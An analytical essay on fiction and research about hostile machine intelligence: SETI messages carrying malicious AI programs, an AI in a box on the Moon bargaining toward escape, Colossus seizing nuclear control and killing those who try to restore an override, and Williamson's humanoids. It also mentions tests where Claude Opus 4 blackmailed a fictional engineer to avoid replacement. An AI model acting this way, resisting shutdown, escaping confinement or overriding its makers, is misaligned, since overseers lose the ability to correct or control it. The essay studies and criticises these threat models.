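Some of the researchers who later studied this danger knew the stories well. Richard Carrigan, a physicist at the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory in Illinois, wrote a novel on the theme with Nancy Carrigan, *The Siren Stars*, which the magazine *Analog* serialised in 1970. Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) mentions both that novel and *A for Andromeda* in its account of his research. The novel appeared more than thirty years before his papers. Writing fiction may have led him to the research question, or the subject may only have interested him all his life.

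In *The Ultimate Hacker*, Carrigan (2004) argued that a SETI signal might contain harmful information and that scientists should look for ways to decontaminate it. His concern was partly practical, because since 1999 the SETI@home project had been sending data from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to millions of home computers, whose owners let them search it for signals when idle. He compared his proposed precautions to the quarantine of the first moon rocks in 1969.

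In a second paper, published in *Acta Astronautica* in 2006, Carrigan focused on the size of messages. He wrote that a sender could transmit huge amounts of information cheaply at the speed of light, and that a message could easily be too long for anyone to see its purpose. He thought scientists could handle a message of less than a hundred kilobytes without many precautions, according to NBC News Clone's *Keeping watch for interstellar viruses*, a rewritten copy of a Space.com story from 2003.

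Carrigan acknowledged the obvious objection that aliens could not write code to run on a computer they had never seen. Marcus Leech tried to quantify this difficulty in *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*. According to the SETI League's *Computer Security Expert Rejects Hacker Hypothesis* (2005), he had helped to run security work at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Leech examined the buffer overflow, a common way of breaking into a computer. A program sets aside a block of memory, the buffer, for incoming data. If it fails to check the data's length, the excess spills into neighbouring memory, where the program keeps the address of the instruction it must return to next. By overwriting this address with a suitable number, an attacker can make the computer run code hidden in the data. Human hackers can do this because they have studied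 the program, but an alien would have to guess.

Leech assumed, in the alien's favor, that it knew people use binary numbers, bytes of eight bits and addresses of 32 bits. He estimated its chance of guessing the layout of the memory at one in 10⁸ and its chance of guessing the address at one in 10⁹, or one in 10¹⁷ for both. Transmitting every combination would take about 80 million years. The alien would also need some 800 bytes of code that worked on an unknown processor and could spread to other machines. Leech counted about 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of that length, supposed that 10⁹ of them would work, and put the overall chance at one in 10²⁰⁰⁸ per attempt. The number of strings is actually closer to 10¹⁹²⁷, but the chance is still negligible.

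Leech admits that several of these figures are guesses, but his conclusion would stand even if he were wrong by a factor of a billion many times over. A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams argued that if a supposed signal from space did work as a computer virus, that would be strong evidence that it had not come from space. Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute was unworried for a different reason. According to NBC News Clone, he pointed out that radio searches average the incoming signal over seconds or minutes, which wipes out any detailed message. Astronomers would probably have to detect a source first and then record its contents.

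### A message that brings its own machine

All this rules out an accidental infection, but in Hoyle and Elliot's story people deliberately build a computer to run the aliens' program. The reader on Centauri Dreams drew the same distinction between a virus, which has to exploit a weakness in an existing system, and a Trojan horse, which the victims bring in themselves.

In *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, Alexey Turchin turns the Trojan horse into a general scheme, which he credits Hoyle with suggesting. In his scheme, the message begins with a beacon to attract astronomers and an introduction to the alien language. Its core is a computer design, a program and bait to get people to run it. The sender teaches the language with pictures, transmitted line by line like early television. Anyone who receives a radio signal must know about radio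 components, so the sender can show photographs of resistors and transistors with a symbol beside each, then use the symbols to draw a circuit.

The circuit can be very simple. A Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a short list of rules, can carry out any calculation that a modern computer can, if it has enough tape and time. The recipients would not have to build the machine, because they could simulate it on an ordinary computer and run the program at a reasonable speed. Turchin thinks it implausible that an alien virus could infect computers directly. In his scheme, human programmers solve the compatibility problem for the aliens. A friendly sender might use similar methods, and *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!* (McConnell, 2021) considers what computer algorithms could add to an ordinary message.

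The full argument for taking this seriously needs six premises:

1. Somebody is transmitting, from too far away to come in person.
2. A program short enough to transmit could outwit people.
3. People could work out how to run it.
4. Somebody would run it.
5. Once it was running, people could not keep it confined.
6. Enough senders are dangerous to make the risk worth worrying about.

Nobody has yet detected such a transmission. But people who pay for SETI must think there is some chance of one, so they can hardly dismiss the danger just because none has been detected. Turchin adds that a message would be a pointless way to attack if aliens could travel at nearly the speed of light, because their ships would arrive soon after it.

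In Turchin's view, the program would only have to beat people at certain things, such as electronics, computer science and strategy against opponents. It would not have to be conscious or resemble a human mind. He imagines a small "seed AI" that can learn and improve itself while its goal stays the same, and he takes an estimate from Carrigan that a human mind amounts to about a gigabyte. Nobody has shown that a gigabyte is enough for such a program, but the sender would have time to transmit more. Carrigan assumed that two dishes the size of Arecibo's could communicate at about 100,000 bits a second, and Leech accepted the figure. At that rate a gigabyte takes 22 hours and a terabyte, a thousand times as much, takes two and a half years.

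### Lem's scientists never find out what they received

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem attacks the third premise, that people could make sense of the message, in his novel *His Master's Voice* (1968). In the book, the signal is a stream of neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything, and it arrives from the direction of the constellation Canis Minor. The Pentagon gathers scientists in the Nevada desert to decode it, and the mathematician Peter Hogarth tells the story in his memoirs. Part of the data yields a recipe for a strange substance. The scientists call it Frog Eggs in its liquid form and Lord of the Flies in a solid form that looks like raw meat and agitates insects. Some of them think it may be the aliens' own living matter, but they cannot find out.

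By the end of the project, the scientists still do not know whether the signal is a message or a natural phenomenon that nobody understands. Their many theories about the senders reveal more about the scientists themselves. The book several times compares the signal to a Rorschach test, the inkblots in which patients see whatever is already on their minds.

Turchin would reply that his sender wants to be understood and has designed the message for beginners. That is a fair answer to part of Lem's case, because people can read a textbook much more easily than a stranger's private papers. But Turchin is too confident when he says there is "no doubt" that the recipients would recognise the pictures. His evidence is that eyes have evolved separately between 50 and 100 times on Earth. That suggests many creatures can see, but understanding a flat picture of a transistor with a symbol next to it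 also requires knowing a convention about what pictures are for.

Lem is closer to Hoyle and Elliot than he first appears on whether people would act on a message. His aliens don't tempt the scientists with anything, but the scientists find their own reason to act. Hogarth and a colleague find that Frog Eggs might carry an atomic blast to a distant place at the speed of light, which would make nuclear deterrence impossible. They investigate in secret, before telling the military, and eventually conclude that the effect is too inaccurate to use. If it had worked, the message could have led to a war even though nobody understood it.

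### Would anybody run the program?

In *A for Andromeda* the bait is an interceptor missile and a medicine. Turchin lists four kinds of bait: a gift that will solve medical and energy problems, power over rivals, protection from some other alien enemy, and access to a galactic internet. The offer of power seems the most dangerous, because it works even on a government that distrusts the aliens. Even if a country that has the message promises never to run the program, its rivals cannot check this, so each has a reason to run it first.

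Centauri Dreams' *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik* (2020) also expects states to compete over a detected signal, and cites the theft of nuclear secrets in the 1940s and the Byzantine Empire's theft of the secret of silk. The Planetary Society (2022) interviewed the astronomer Jason Wright about a more hopeful paper, which expects governments to behave better. Both sides are arguing from analogy, since no government has ever had an alien message to hide. The historical cases show states stealing valuable knowledge from one another, but those states already knew that the knowledge was valuable.

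The existing rules for SETI scientists don't resolve this. Under their Declaration of Principles, they should announce a confirmed detection openly and share the recordings. That makes it harder for one government to keep the message to itself, as the Ministry of Defence does in the serial, but it also lets anyone try to run the program. Turchin expects that out of tens of thousands of people, somebody would run it from curiosity. He would keep the signal's content and position secret, forbid anyone to run alien programs, and jam dangerous transmissions by satellite. He would also put off deliberate searches until people have their own superintelligence, an AI far better than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Most of this depends on a few trusted people keeping the secret, but in Hoyle and Elliot's story the trusted people ran the program and one of their colleagues sold the plans.

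Cooper (2026), in *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse*, reports that scientists led by Michael Garrett, director of the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics, are revising the Declaration. The draft calls for safe handling and storage of data but has no explicit rule about hostile content. Garrett considers concern about such content legitimate. He also notes that a plain tone carrying no information, as the Wow! signal of 1977 appeared to be, could not do this kind of harm.

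Turchin also gives a case for running the program deliberately. If 99 per cent of civilisations at our stage die out, and the alien program has a 50 per cent chance of saving us and a 50 per cent chance of killing us, running it would raise our chance of survival from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. The arithmetic is right, but the recipients could not establish either chance of survival, and a hostile sender would try to persuade them that it was very low without the program and very high with it.

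### A computer on the Moon

A cautious government might try to study the program in isolation. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible*, argue that no such precaution can be certain to work. They accept that people could print a simple image or a plain text and examine it on paper, where only its meaning could do harm. But the sender would probably compress a long message, and the instructions for unpacking it are themselves a program. Nobody could work through billions of steps by hand, so scientists would have to run alien code to read the message.

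Hippke and Learned rely here on the difficulty of inspecting so much material. A proof that Henry Rice published in 1953 adds a mathematical obstacle: no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. Programmers can still prove that particular programs are safe, but these are usually programs they wrote with that in mind, and a hostile sender would be unlikely to write one that way.

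Their thought experiment starts with a message whose senders say they are friends and have included a galactic library, in the form of an artificial intelligence that will learn our language and answer questions. A small government group runs it on a computer in a box on the Moon, with remote-controlled fusion bombs so that they can end the experiment at any time. They have to talk to the AI, since running it would otherwise be pointless. It offers a cure for cancer in exchange for 10 per cent more computing capacity. This seems a good bargain, but accepting it starts a trade with no obvious point at which to stop. The cure may turn out to be a design for tiny machines that nobody understands. The AI may tell a guard that it can save his dying daughter. News may leak out, and a movement on Earth may demand the AI's release out of pity or religious hope.

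In this scenario, as at Thorness, the AI gets what it wants by being useful, and the fusion bombs protect nobody if the people in charge of them don't want to use them. Cooper also cites tests in which the AI company Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4 would blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid replacement. The tests are evidence that an AI system may try to pressure people, but not that a prepared team would give in.

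Hippke and Learned go further and claim that the AI will eventually escape, because it has some chance of doing so in every period. If the chance is 1 per cent a year, the probability that it is still in the box after *n* years is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to one half after 69 years and keeps falling towards zero. But this assumes that the experiment never ends and that the yearly chance doesn't shrink. If the keepers learned from experience and halved the risk each year, starting from 1 per cent, the total chance of escape would never exceed 2 per cent. They could also run the program for a week and then blow it up. So the argument is strong against confining such an AI for ever but much weaker against running it briefly, although anything the keepers learned in that week would already have left the box.

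The standard of certainty is also very demanding, since people use new medicines and human software that nobody can certify as perfectly safe. Hippke and Learned seem to recognise this. They explain why a risk-averse recipient should destroy any complex message, but they conclude that the danger is very small and the possible benefit very large, and they "strongly encourage" people to read it.

### What would the sender get out of it?

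Hippke and Learned say that a malicious message is cheaper than a fleet of battleships. That is true, but it gives no reason to attack. A sender 170 light years away would wait at least 340 years for any return. Shostak doubts that beings so far ahead of us technically would find us suitable targets, and the astronomer Carl Sagan believed that any civilisation that lasted long enough to send powerful signals must be peaceful. In Sagan's novel *Contact* (1985), people build a machine from alien instructions without knowing what it does, and it turns out to be a means of transport.

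If the senders in *A for Andromeda* plan to replace humanity with their own kind, their aim is comprehensible, because they would gain a colony on a planet they cannot reach. Turchin suggests other motives, including removing future competitors and preserving a civilisation by transmitting its members as data. He replies to Sagan that one hostile civilisation is enough, even if the rest are kind.

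Turchin's more interesting argument doesn't require the senders to have a motive. A message that, perhaps by accident, made its recipients build transmitters and send it on would multiply as a chain letter does, but messages that merely inform people would not. Turchin estimates that people spend about a hundred-millionth of their resources on sending messages to the stars, while a civilisation controlled by such a program would spend a large share of its resources. He puts the difference at a factor of ten million. If there were one infected civilisation for every ten million healthy ones, a signal that reached us would be as likely to come from the infected one as from one of the healthy ones.

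This calculation assumes that one planet's habits are typical of all the healthy civilisations in the galaxy, and a few generous broadcasters would change the result completely. It also implies that we should detect many signals. Turchin himself says that competition between such messages would favour stronger signals, so we might expect many of them from different sources, and he concedes that we don't see this. Nicoll suggests that the aliens' method in *A for Andromeda* would explain the Great Silence, the puzzle of why we hear nothing from other civilisations. It might if each victim simply died, but in Turchin's account the victims become transmitters, so the lack of signals is evidence against his account unless these transmitters are extremely rare or far away. He thinks the necessary combination of conditions is not very probable, but asks for precautions because the result could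 be human extinction.

### Pluribus leaves out the computer

Later works have reused the plot. In the film *Species* (1995), astronomers receive instructions for a limitless fuel and then for a hybrid of human and alien. In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), researchers wake a hostile intelligence in an ancient archive. The most recent version is the television series *Pluribus* (2025). As Cooper describes the opening, astronomers at the Very Large Array in New Mexico detect a signal from the Kepler-22 system, 600 light years away, which repeats every 78 seconds. It contains the recipe for a virus made of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. Scientists make the virus, which escapes from their laboratory and joins all but 13 people, who are immune, into a single mind.

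The aliens in *Pluribus* need far less cooperation than those in *A for Andromeda*. Once a few scientists have made the virus, nobody else has to agree to anything, so the aliens do not have to offer a cabinet missiles or sell a medicine to Intel. But Cooper points out that viruses are closely adapted to the creatures they infect, and that senders 600 light years away would not know the details of human biology. Leech makes the same objection about processors. Hoyle and Elliot dealt with this problem in 1961 by having their computer question its builders about life on Earth before it designed anything to live there.

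## Colossus: a computer given command of nuclear weapons

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), a government gives a computer command of its nuclear weapons and ensures that nobody can switch it off. Colossus therefore has weapons and protection from the start, whereas the computer in *A for Andromeda* has to win the military's protection with an interceptor and a medicine. Colossus goes on to complete a takeover, which neither that computer nor Hoyle's Cloud does.

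Jones (1918–1981) was a Royal Navy commander in the Second World War, and *Colossus* was his first novel. Joseph Sargent directed the film, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), which once had the working title *The Day the World Changed Hands*. It cost about $2 million and took about $309,000 at the cinemas that the trade paper *Variety* tracked, so few people can have seen it on its first release.

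### A President who wants to be rid of the decision

In the first chapter of the novel, which BingeBooks reprints, Professor Charles Forbin goes to the White House to report that Colossus is ready after twelve years' work. The country is now called the United States of North America. Forbin is in his early fifties, and the President remarks that Truman held office when Forbin was in diapers, so the year must be near 2000. *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones* (Dellinger, 2019) places the story in the late twenty-second century, which fits the sequels but not this chapter.

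Forbin passes through double gates, a body search and corridors full of cameras, and thinks that little of this will be needed once Colossus is running. He wonders whether the President understands what that means for his own power. The President is mainly relieved. He recalls the sign on Truman's desk about where the buck stops, and says that Colossus will take "the big buck of a mega-million lives". His government expects a machine without emotions to be safer than a man, who might panic at a false alarm or fall for an enemy's trick.

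Forbin tries to explain his unease with a story about an insecticide. It killed the insects that fed on red mites, so the mites multiplied and the army had to clear thousands of acres with flame-throwers. The President answers that they beat the mites in the end. Forbin agrees, but points out that they could withdraw the insecticide, but with Colossus "there is no way of walking back". He says that the whole point of the project is to make Colossus unstoppable.

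Forbin also describes the final inspection. His staff had run out of faults to find, and a study at Yale concluded that Colossus could check itself better than they could. Colossus examined its own workings for three days and nights and reported that it was satisfied. This frightens Forbin a little, and it should frighten him more, because a machine with flawed judgement would use the same judgement to look for the flaw. But he has no specific defect to report, and he accepts the order to switch it on. Dellinger mentions a colleague with similar worries who suggests banning *Frankenstein* for scientists. Forbin replies that non-scientists should have to read it.

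### The line to Moscow

The President announces on television that the defence of the free world has been "the responsibility of a machine" since eight o'clock that morning, as quoted in Kirkus Reviews (1967). Colossus soon reports that the Soviet Union has a similar machine. In the film, the CIA director admits that his agency had noticed a large Soviet project but did not know what it was. The Soviets then reveal their computer, Guardian, and both machines ask for a direct line to each other. Forbin is surprised that Colossus has asked for anything, but the request seems to fit its job. Both governments agree after taking precautions to protect their secrets, according to TCM's *The Forbin Project*.

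In the film, the machines begin with multiplication tables, which amuses the scientists. They soon move on to mathematics nobody can follow, in a language only they understand. The two leaders worry about what else the machines may be passing on and cut the line. Both machines demand that it be restored, and when the leaders refuse, Colossus launches a missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian launches one at Texas.

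The leaders give in. In the novel, they do so in time for the machines to destroy both missiles before they reach their targets, though the explosions still kill thousands. In the film, Colossus stops the Soviet missile, but it is too late to stop the American one, which destroys an oil field and a nearby town in Siberia. Washington tells the press that a test missile went off course, and Moscow blames a meteorite. Both governments are now hiding from their own citizens that they no longer control their weapons.

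From then on, Colossus and Guardian act together and rule by threat, aiming the two arsenals at the rest of the world. They decide that Guardian's designer, called Kupri in the novel and Kuprin in the film, is redundant, and order Soviet agents to kill him. In the film, they threaten to launch a missile at Moscow if the Soviets refuse. The machines now control the Soviet state, which still has its leaders, agents and chain of command but uses them to murder the scientist who might have helped it.

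Colossus puts Forbin under constant watch by camera and microphone. To get a private channel to his colleagues, he claims that Cleo Markham, one of his scientists, is his mistress. TCM quotes their negotiation from the film, in which Colossus asks how many nights a week Forbin requires sex. Forbin says every night. Colossus replies that it asked what he requires, not what he wants, and he settles for four. It grants him privacy because it doesn't understand this part of human life and has to take his word for it.

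The conspirators' best plan is to tamper with the warheads during routine maintenance, since Colossus needs human crews to service its missiles. In the film this would take three years. Meanwhile, two programmers try to overload the machine with a doctored test program, and Colossus has them shot. It has also been watching the work on the warheads. In the novel it detonates one of them in its silo and fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles as punishment. In the film it blows up two missiles in place, one in each country, and kills thousands. It then orders an even larger computer, to be built on an island that it will clear of people. The island is the Isle of Wight in the novel and Crete, which has half a million inhabitants, in the film.

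### Why the makers cannot get back in

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by making the enemy expect retaliation. If a human leader has to order that retaliation, the enemy can hope that the first bombs will kill him, or that he will hesitate because destroying the enemy's cities won't bring back his own. A machine that retaliates automatically removes this hope, but only if the enemy knows about it, so the President wants to publish diagrams and photographs of Colossus. The film *WarGames* (1983) starts from the same worry about human hesitation, when some missile officers fail to turn their keys in a drill.

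An enemy would try to disable Colossus, so its builders put it under the Rocky Mountains. In the film, they also give it its own reactor and a radioactive moat. They have to leave out any code or switch that would let a person overrule it, because an enemy could steal the code, kidnap the person who knows it, or frighten the President into using it. Kirkus Reviews quotes the boast that "no human being can touch Colossus". The economist Thomas Schelling had explained the principle in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960): people who visibly cannot back down make more convincing threats.

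Each of these steps makes sense if the danger comes from outside. But the moat keeps out Forbin as well as a Soviet saboteur, and because the designers left out an override that an enemy could steal, the President has no override either. By the definition used earlier, the leaders lose control when they activate Colossus, even though it is still doing what everyone wants. They find out only when they want something different, and by then the machines will sacrifice a few thousand lives to keep the line between Colossus and Guardian open.

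An online essay on the film, *Colossus*, observes that viewers have to accept that both superpowers would give up control for good, and calls the President bizarrely complacent. His relief in the first chapter of the novel makes the complacency easier to believe. The strategic reason for giving up control is less convincing. A country needs to be sure that it can retaliate, but by 1966 the United States already had missile submarines, which an enemy could not find and destroy all at once. A president could therefore wait, check the warning and think before responding.

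Colossus also has powers that retaliation does not require. A device that could fire only after bombs had landed might go off by mistake, but it could not fire at Siberia in a dispute over a telephone line, or aim at Los Angeles. Jones's government has combined automatic retaliation with a computer that chooses targets, strikes first and decides which incoming missiles to let through. The story is a fair warning against making that combination irreversible, but much weaker evidence that deterrence leads to it.

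### Peace on the machine's terms

Near the end of the film, Colossus broadcasts its terms to the world in a speech that TCM quotes at length. People can have "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death". Colossus argues that man is his own worst enemy and says it will restrain him. It says it has killed thousands to establish control and prevent the deaths of millions later, and it promises to end famine, over-population and disease. It claims that freedom is an illusion, that people will therefore lose only their pride, and that they should find it less humiliating to obey a machine than to obey one another. Colossus predicts that in time they will defend its rule out of self-interest.

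In a line quoted by Strange Horizons, Colossus also announces that its makers built it to prevent war and that it has now done so, which is true. In the novel, Forbin assures the President that the machine meets every requirement, and it continues to meet them. Its makers also wanted to stay in charge of their own countries, but they apparently thought this too obvious to include in the requirements. Researchers now call this a failure of alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend.

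The arithmetic in the speech favours Colossus more than Forbin would like. If Colossus kills *K* people to establish its rule, and without it there is a probability *p* of a war that kills *M*, it saves lives on average when *p* × *M* is greater than *K*. Suppose it kills ten thousand people and the war would kill a hundred million. Its rule then saves lives on average if the chance of war is above one in ten thousand, and few people during the Cold War would have put the chance lower than that. If Colossus also kills three million people in Los Angeles, the chance has to be above about 3 per cent, which is still not absurd over several decades. Anyone who wants to reject the offer therefore needs a reason other than the number of deaths.

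One reason is that peace doesn't require most of what Colossus demands. Once it controls both arsenals, it can prevent a nuclear war between the superpowers by declining to launch. The risk that people would build new bombs or fight with tanks would justify inspections and a ban on armies, but not absolute authority over everything. Its claim that it was forced to kill thousands is also hard to accept. The first missiles flew because two governments had disconnected a cable, when neither was attacking anyone.

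A more serious problem is that people cannot make Colossus keep its promises, although its missiles give them good reason to believe its threats. If it decides in twenty years that peace requires fewer people, nobody can hold it to the terms it offered, and over-population is already on its list of problems to solve. The bargain would be acceptable only if people knew before agreeing that Colossus's aims were good and would always remain so, or if they had some way to correct it. Its builders left out any means of correction, and Colossus kills people for trying to restore one.

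Colossus would also have to understand the people whose lives it proposes to improve. In the first sequel, five years into its reign, it is still running experiments to find out what human emotions are. Dellinger describes one that tests whether an artist will give his life to save the *Mona Lisa*, which he does.

The remark about freedom is partly true. Ordinary citizens in 1966 had little say in whether their leaders launched the missiles, and the President in the novel keeps Colossus secret from the public until it is running. But voters can replace a president, and even a dictator eventually dies, while people can neither vote Colossus out nor outlive it. If people came to love Colossus, as it predicts, that would not prove much, because by then they would have lived for years under a ruler that beheads its opponents.

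Forbin doesn't argue any of this. In the novel, after Los Angeles, he asks Colossus to kill him, and it assures him that he will come to respect and even love it. He answers "Never!", and the film ends there. The novel adds one more word, "Never?", which leaves his resistance in doubt. SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes the film's message as the usual one, that it is better to be human and idiotic, even at the risk of a third world war, than to surrender to machines. The filmmakers probably intended that message, but they gave nearly all the arguments to Colossus.

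### Help from Mars

Jones continued the story in *The Fall of Colossus* (1974). War and poverty have disappeared, a religious movement called the Sect worships the machine, and a secret police enforces its rule. Forbin lives on the Isle of Wight, where, according to the opening pages on BingeBooks, no locals remain and Colossus is his "Master". He dislikes the worship but has accepted Colossus's rule. Cleo, now his wife, belongs to an underground group that wants to destroy the machine, as does Edward Blake, who is in charge of the information that goes into it.

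Cleo is on a beach with her son when she receives a radio message from Mars. The Martians know that she belongs to the resistance and offer to help. They say they are afraid that Colossus will extend its rule to Mars, which is a believable motive. Jones's Martians ask for a circuit diagram of one of the input terminals and a sample of the data that Colossus receives, whereas Leech's imaginary alien hacker had to guess how its target worked. Blake has access to both the diagram and the data.

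The Sect arrests Cleo, and Colossus sends her to Tahiti for one of its experiments on emotion. Forbin finally joins the plot when Blake tells him what is happening to her there. He travels in disguise to Newfoundland and then to Central Park in New York, where he receives a transmission containing a mathematical problem he cannot understand. Blake enters it into Colossus. Colossus starts to make mistakes in its speech, tries to warn Forbin about a danger from space it has been preparing for, and breaks down before it can finish. Two objects have left Mars, and Forbin receives a message that the Martians are coming and that he must not restart Colossus.

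The plot resembles that of *A for Andromeda*, but here the Martians use freedom as bait for people who have excellent reasons to want it. The conspirators run a program they cannot read because they hate Colossus, which it will destroy. They have nobody to consult, since any expert who might have understood the problem works for Colossus or fears it. Colossus is also partly to blame, because it had foreseen the attack but apparently explained it to no one until it was collapsing. It never had to persuade anyone, so it had probably lost the habit of giving reasons.

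Destroying the machine does not restore the old governments either. Colossus had centralized all power, so a successor could take it over, and Blake immediately tries to. He threatens the world's capitals with the automated fleets of replica battleships used in the Sea War Game, a televised contest with which Colossus had replaced national rivalry.

In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977) the Martians turn out to be the two moons of Mars, Phobos and Deimos, which arrive as black spheres. They want half of the Earth's oxygen to shield them from radiation from the Crab Nebula. Losing it would kill about a quarter of humanity. Forbin objects, but as Dellinger notes, their logic is as machinelike as Colossus's. Blake goes to Colorado to restart the original computer under the mountain, hoping it will defend humanity. It studies the situation and sides with the Martians, because the sun will one day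 swallow the Earth and people will then need Mars as a refuge.

Forbin takes one of the old battleships and destroys the machine that collects the oxygen, but dies doing so. Colossus then negotiates a much slower extraction that people can survive, and it remains humanity's guardian until people can look after themselves. So the man who said "Never!" dies resisting a plan that Colossus had approved, and Colossus then gets much of what it asked for in the first book. Jones may have changed his mind about the machine, or he may have needed something strong enough to face the Martians. The ending depends on Colossus accepting a gentler plan, which nobody could have forced it to do.

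### Who makes the decision in reality

No government is known to have given a machine the authority to launch nuclear weapons on its own. The Soviet Union came closest with a system called Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s. According to people who worked on it, leaders could activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, authority would pass to a few officers in a bunker, who could launch a rocket that transmitted firing orders to the missiles. The designers considered leaving out the officers but decided against it. One purpose was to let an ageing leader wait after a doubtful warning, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. The President wants similar relief from Colossus. But the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so the system lost much of its value as a deterrent.

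Governments have since moved towards an explicit rule that people must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France each committed to this in 2022, and about sixty countries endorsed similar language at a conference on military AI in Seoul in September 2024. China did not, but that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that human beings, not AI, should control the decision. In December 2024 Congress wrote into American law a policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. Russia has made no equally clear public commitment. In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, with the United States and Russia both voting against it.

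These are mostly declarations, and other countries cannot inspect a rival's command system to check compliance. Still, they rule out the arrangement in Jones's novel. Governments also have a selfish reason to mean them, since few leaders, unlike Jones's President, would want to hand their most important power to a machine.

The declarations contain less about the machines that inform the decision. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve the speed and quality of nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions itself. A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and a president may have only minutes to decide after the warning reaches him. If an AI system has sorted the sensor data, judged the attack to be real and ranked the possible replies, the president still gives the order, but he has little time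 to check the system's work, much like the official in the rent office with two hundred files on her desk.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. Petrov later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, that ground radar showed nothing, and that he didn't trust the new system. He would have had less reason to doubt the warning if the system had been right for ten years.

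## Machines that rule by being useful: Williamson and Asimov

Colossus promises people peace and plenty, but they obey it because it has aimed missiles at their cities. In two earlier stories, Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) and Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines built to protect people end up governing them without missiles, and most people go along because the machines do their work so well. Williamson treats this as a catastrophe, while Asimov's heroine thinks it may be wonderful.

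Both stories appeared in the same American magazine, edited by John W. Campbell. In *Doorway Into Time*, an anthology that includes Williamson's story, Moskowitz (1966) describes how Campbell gave his writers ideas and demanded elaborate rewrites. He also quotes Campbell's view that a modern author should care less about a new weapon than about its effects on politics, the economy and culture. That may help explain why both stories contain so much about bank loans and steel production.

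### The humanoids come to Two Rivers

Underhill, the main character of "With Folded Hands", sells clumsy household androids in a small town. One day he finds a new building on a block that had been vacant and, inside it, a slim black machine that greets him by name. In the original text in *Astounding Science Fiction* (1947), the sign on the window reads "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". The machines call themselves humanoids and treat these words as their supreme law, the Prime Directive. A single brain on a distant planet, Wing IV, controls them all.

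The humanoids get into the town by offering free trials. A humanoid does all of a household's work, and in return the owner signs over his property, which the humanoids describe as a legal formality. Underhill refuses. Nobody threatens him, but his bank, where the humanoids have deposited a great deal of money, won't lend him any more. One of his salesmen resigns because his own humanoid has told him that he doesn't have to work. When Underhill drives through a stop light, the officer who comes after him is a humanoid "temporarily" helping the police. His bankruptcy takes only a few days because all the judges and lawyers already have humanoid assistants. The humanoids control the bank, the police and the courts before most residents know there is anything to resist.

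Underhill's wife, Aurora, is delighted at first. Her humanoid cooks, cleans, does her hair and gives their daughter music lessons. Then it keeps her away from the stove and the knives and takes her sewing needles, because she might hurt herself. It removes her novels because they are about unhappy people in dangerous situations, and her sweets because the slightest excess weight shortens life. The new doors have no handles, so a humanoid has to open them. With a humanoid standing at his elbow, Aurora begs her husband to get rid of the machines, and he has to tell her they can't.

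### How protection becomes government

The Underhills' lodger, a sick old man called Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. Decades earlier, on Wing IV, he had published equations about atomic forces, and other people used them to build a weapon that killed almost everything on the planet. He built the humanoids to repair the damage and to save people from themselves. Politicians and military adventurers wanted robots they could use to loot other worlds, so he made the central brain defend the Prime Directive against anyone who tried to change it. Like the builders of Colossus, he could then no longer change his own machine, although he had ordered the humanoids never to touch him or interfere with him unless he asked.

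Sledge learned what he had done from a man who came to kill him. The humanoids overpowered the man and took him to an operating room. When Sledge next saw him, the man had a silly grin and kept whispering that he liked the humanoids. The humanoids told Sledge that many people had needed brain surgery, drugs or hypnosis to make them happy under the Prime Directive.

The route from the instruction to the operating room has five steps:

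1. The humanoids must guard people from harm, and they count any risk of injury as harm, however small.
2. Almost everything people do for themselves carries some risk, so the humanoids must do it for them.
3. People will not reliably stop taking risks, so the humanoids must supervise them all the time, which requires control of houses, roads and businesses.
4. Anyone who tries to stop the humanoids or change the Prime Directive endangers everybody they protect, so they must prevent it.
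5. Unhappiness is a harm too. If someone is still unhappy in perfect safety, the humanoids look for the fault in his brain.

Most of the harm comes from the first step. Suppose an activity gives a person a benefit *b* and has a probability *p* of causing an injury of size *H*. A sensible guardian allows the activity when *b* is greater than *p* × *H*, and so would allow sewing. The humanoids in effect leave out *b*. They care about happiness, but because they can produce it by surgery, they don't consider any hobby worth the risk of a pricked finger.

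Williamson wants the reader to reject this step. Sledge says he should have left people free to risk their lives, and to choose and take the consequences. In its tagline for the story, the magazine blames the same part of the instruction, saying that serving and obeying mankind was good but protecting it meant destroying it.

This is only partly literal obedience, in which a machine carries out the words of an order and ignores what the speaker meant, because the words also include "obey" and the humanoids constantly disobey people. They put guarding above obeying, and since they can always find some danger, they never have to obey. Sledge's personal immunity fails for the same reason. When he went to the central brain to change its relays, the humanoids overpowered him, put him on a ship and told him never to return.

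Sledge and Underhill build a weapon on a kitchen table, meant to destroy Wing IV from a hundred light years away. It doesn't work, and a humanoid breaks the lock and disconnects it. After an operation, Sledge wakes up contented, with no memory of having invented anything. Underhill tells the humanoids that he is happy too, so that they won't operate on him, and goes home to sit with folded hands.

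### Asimov's Machines make small mistakes

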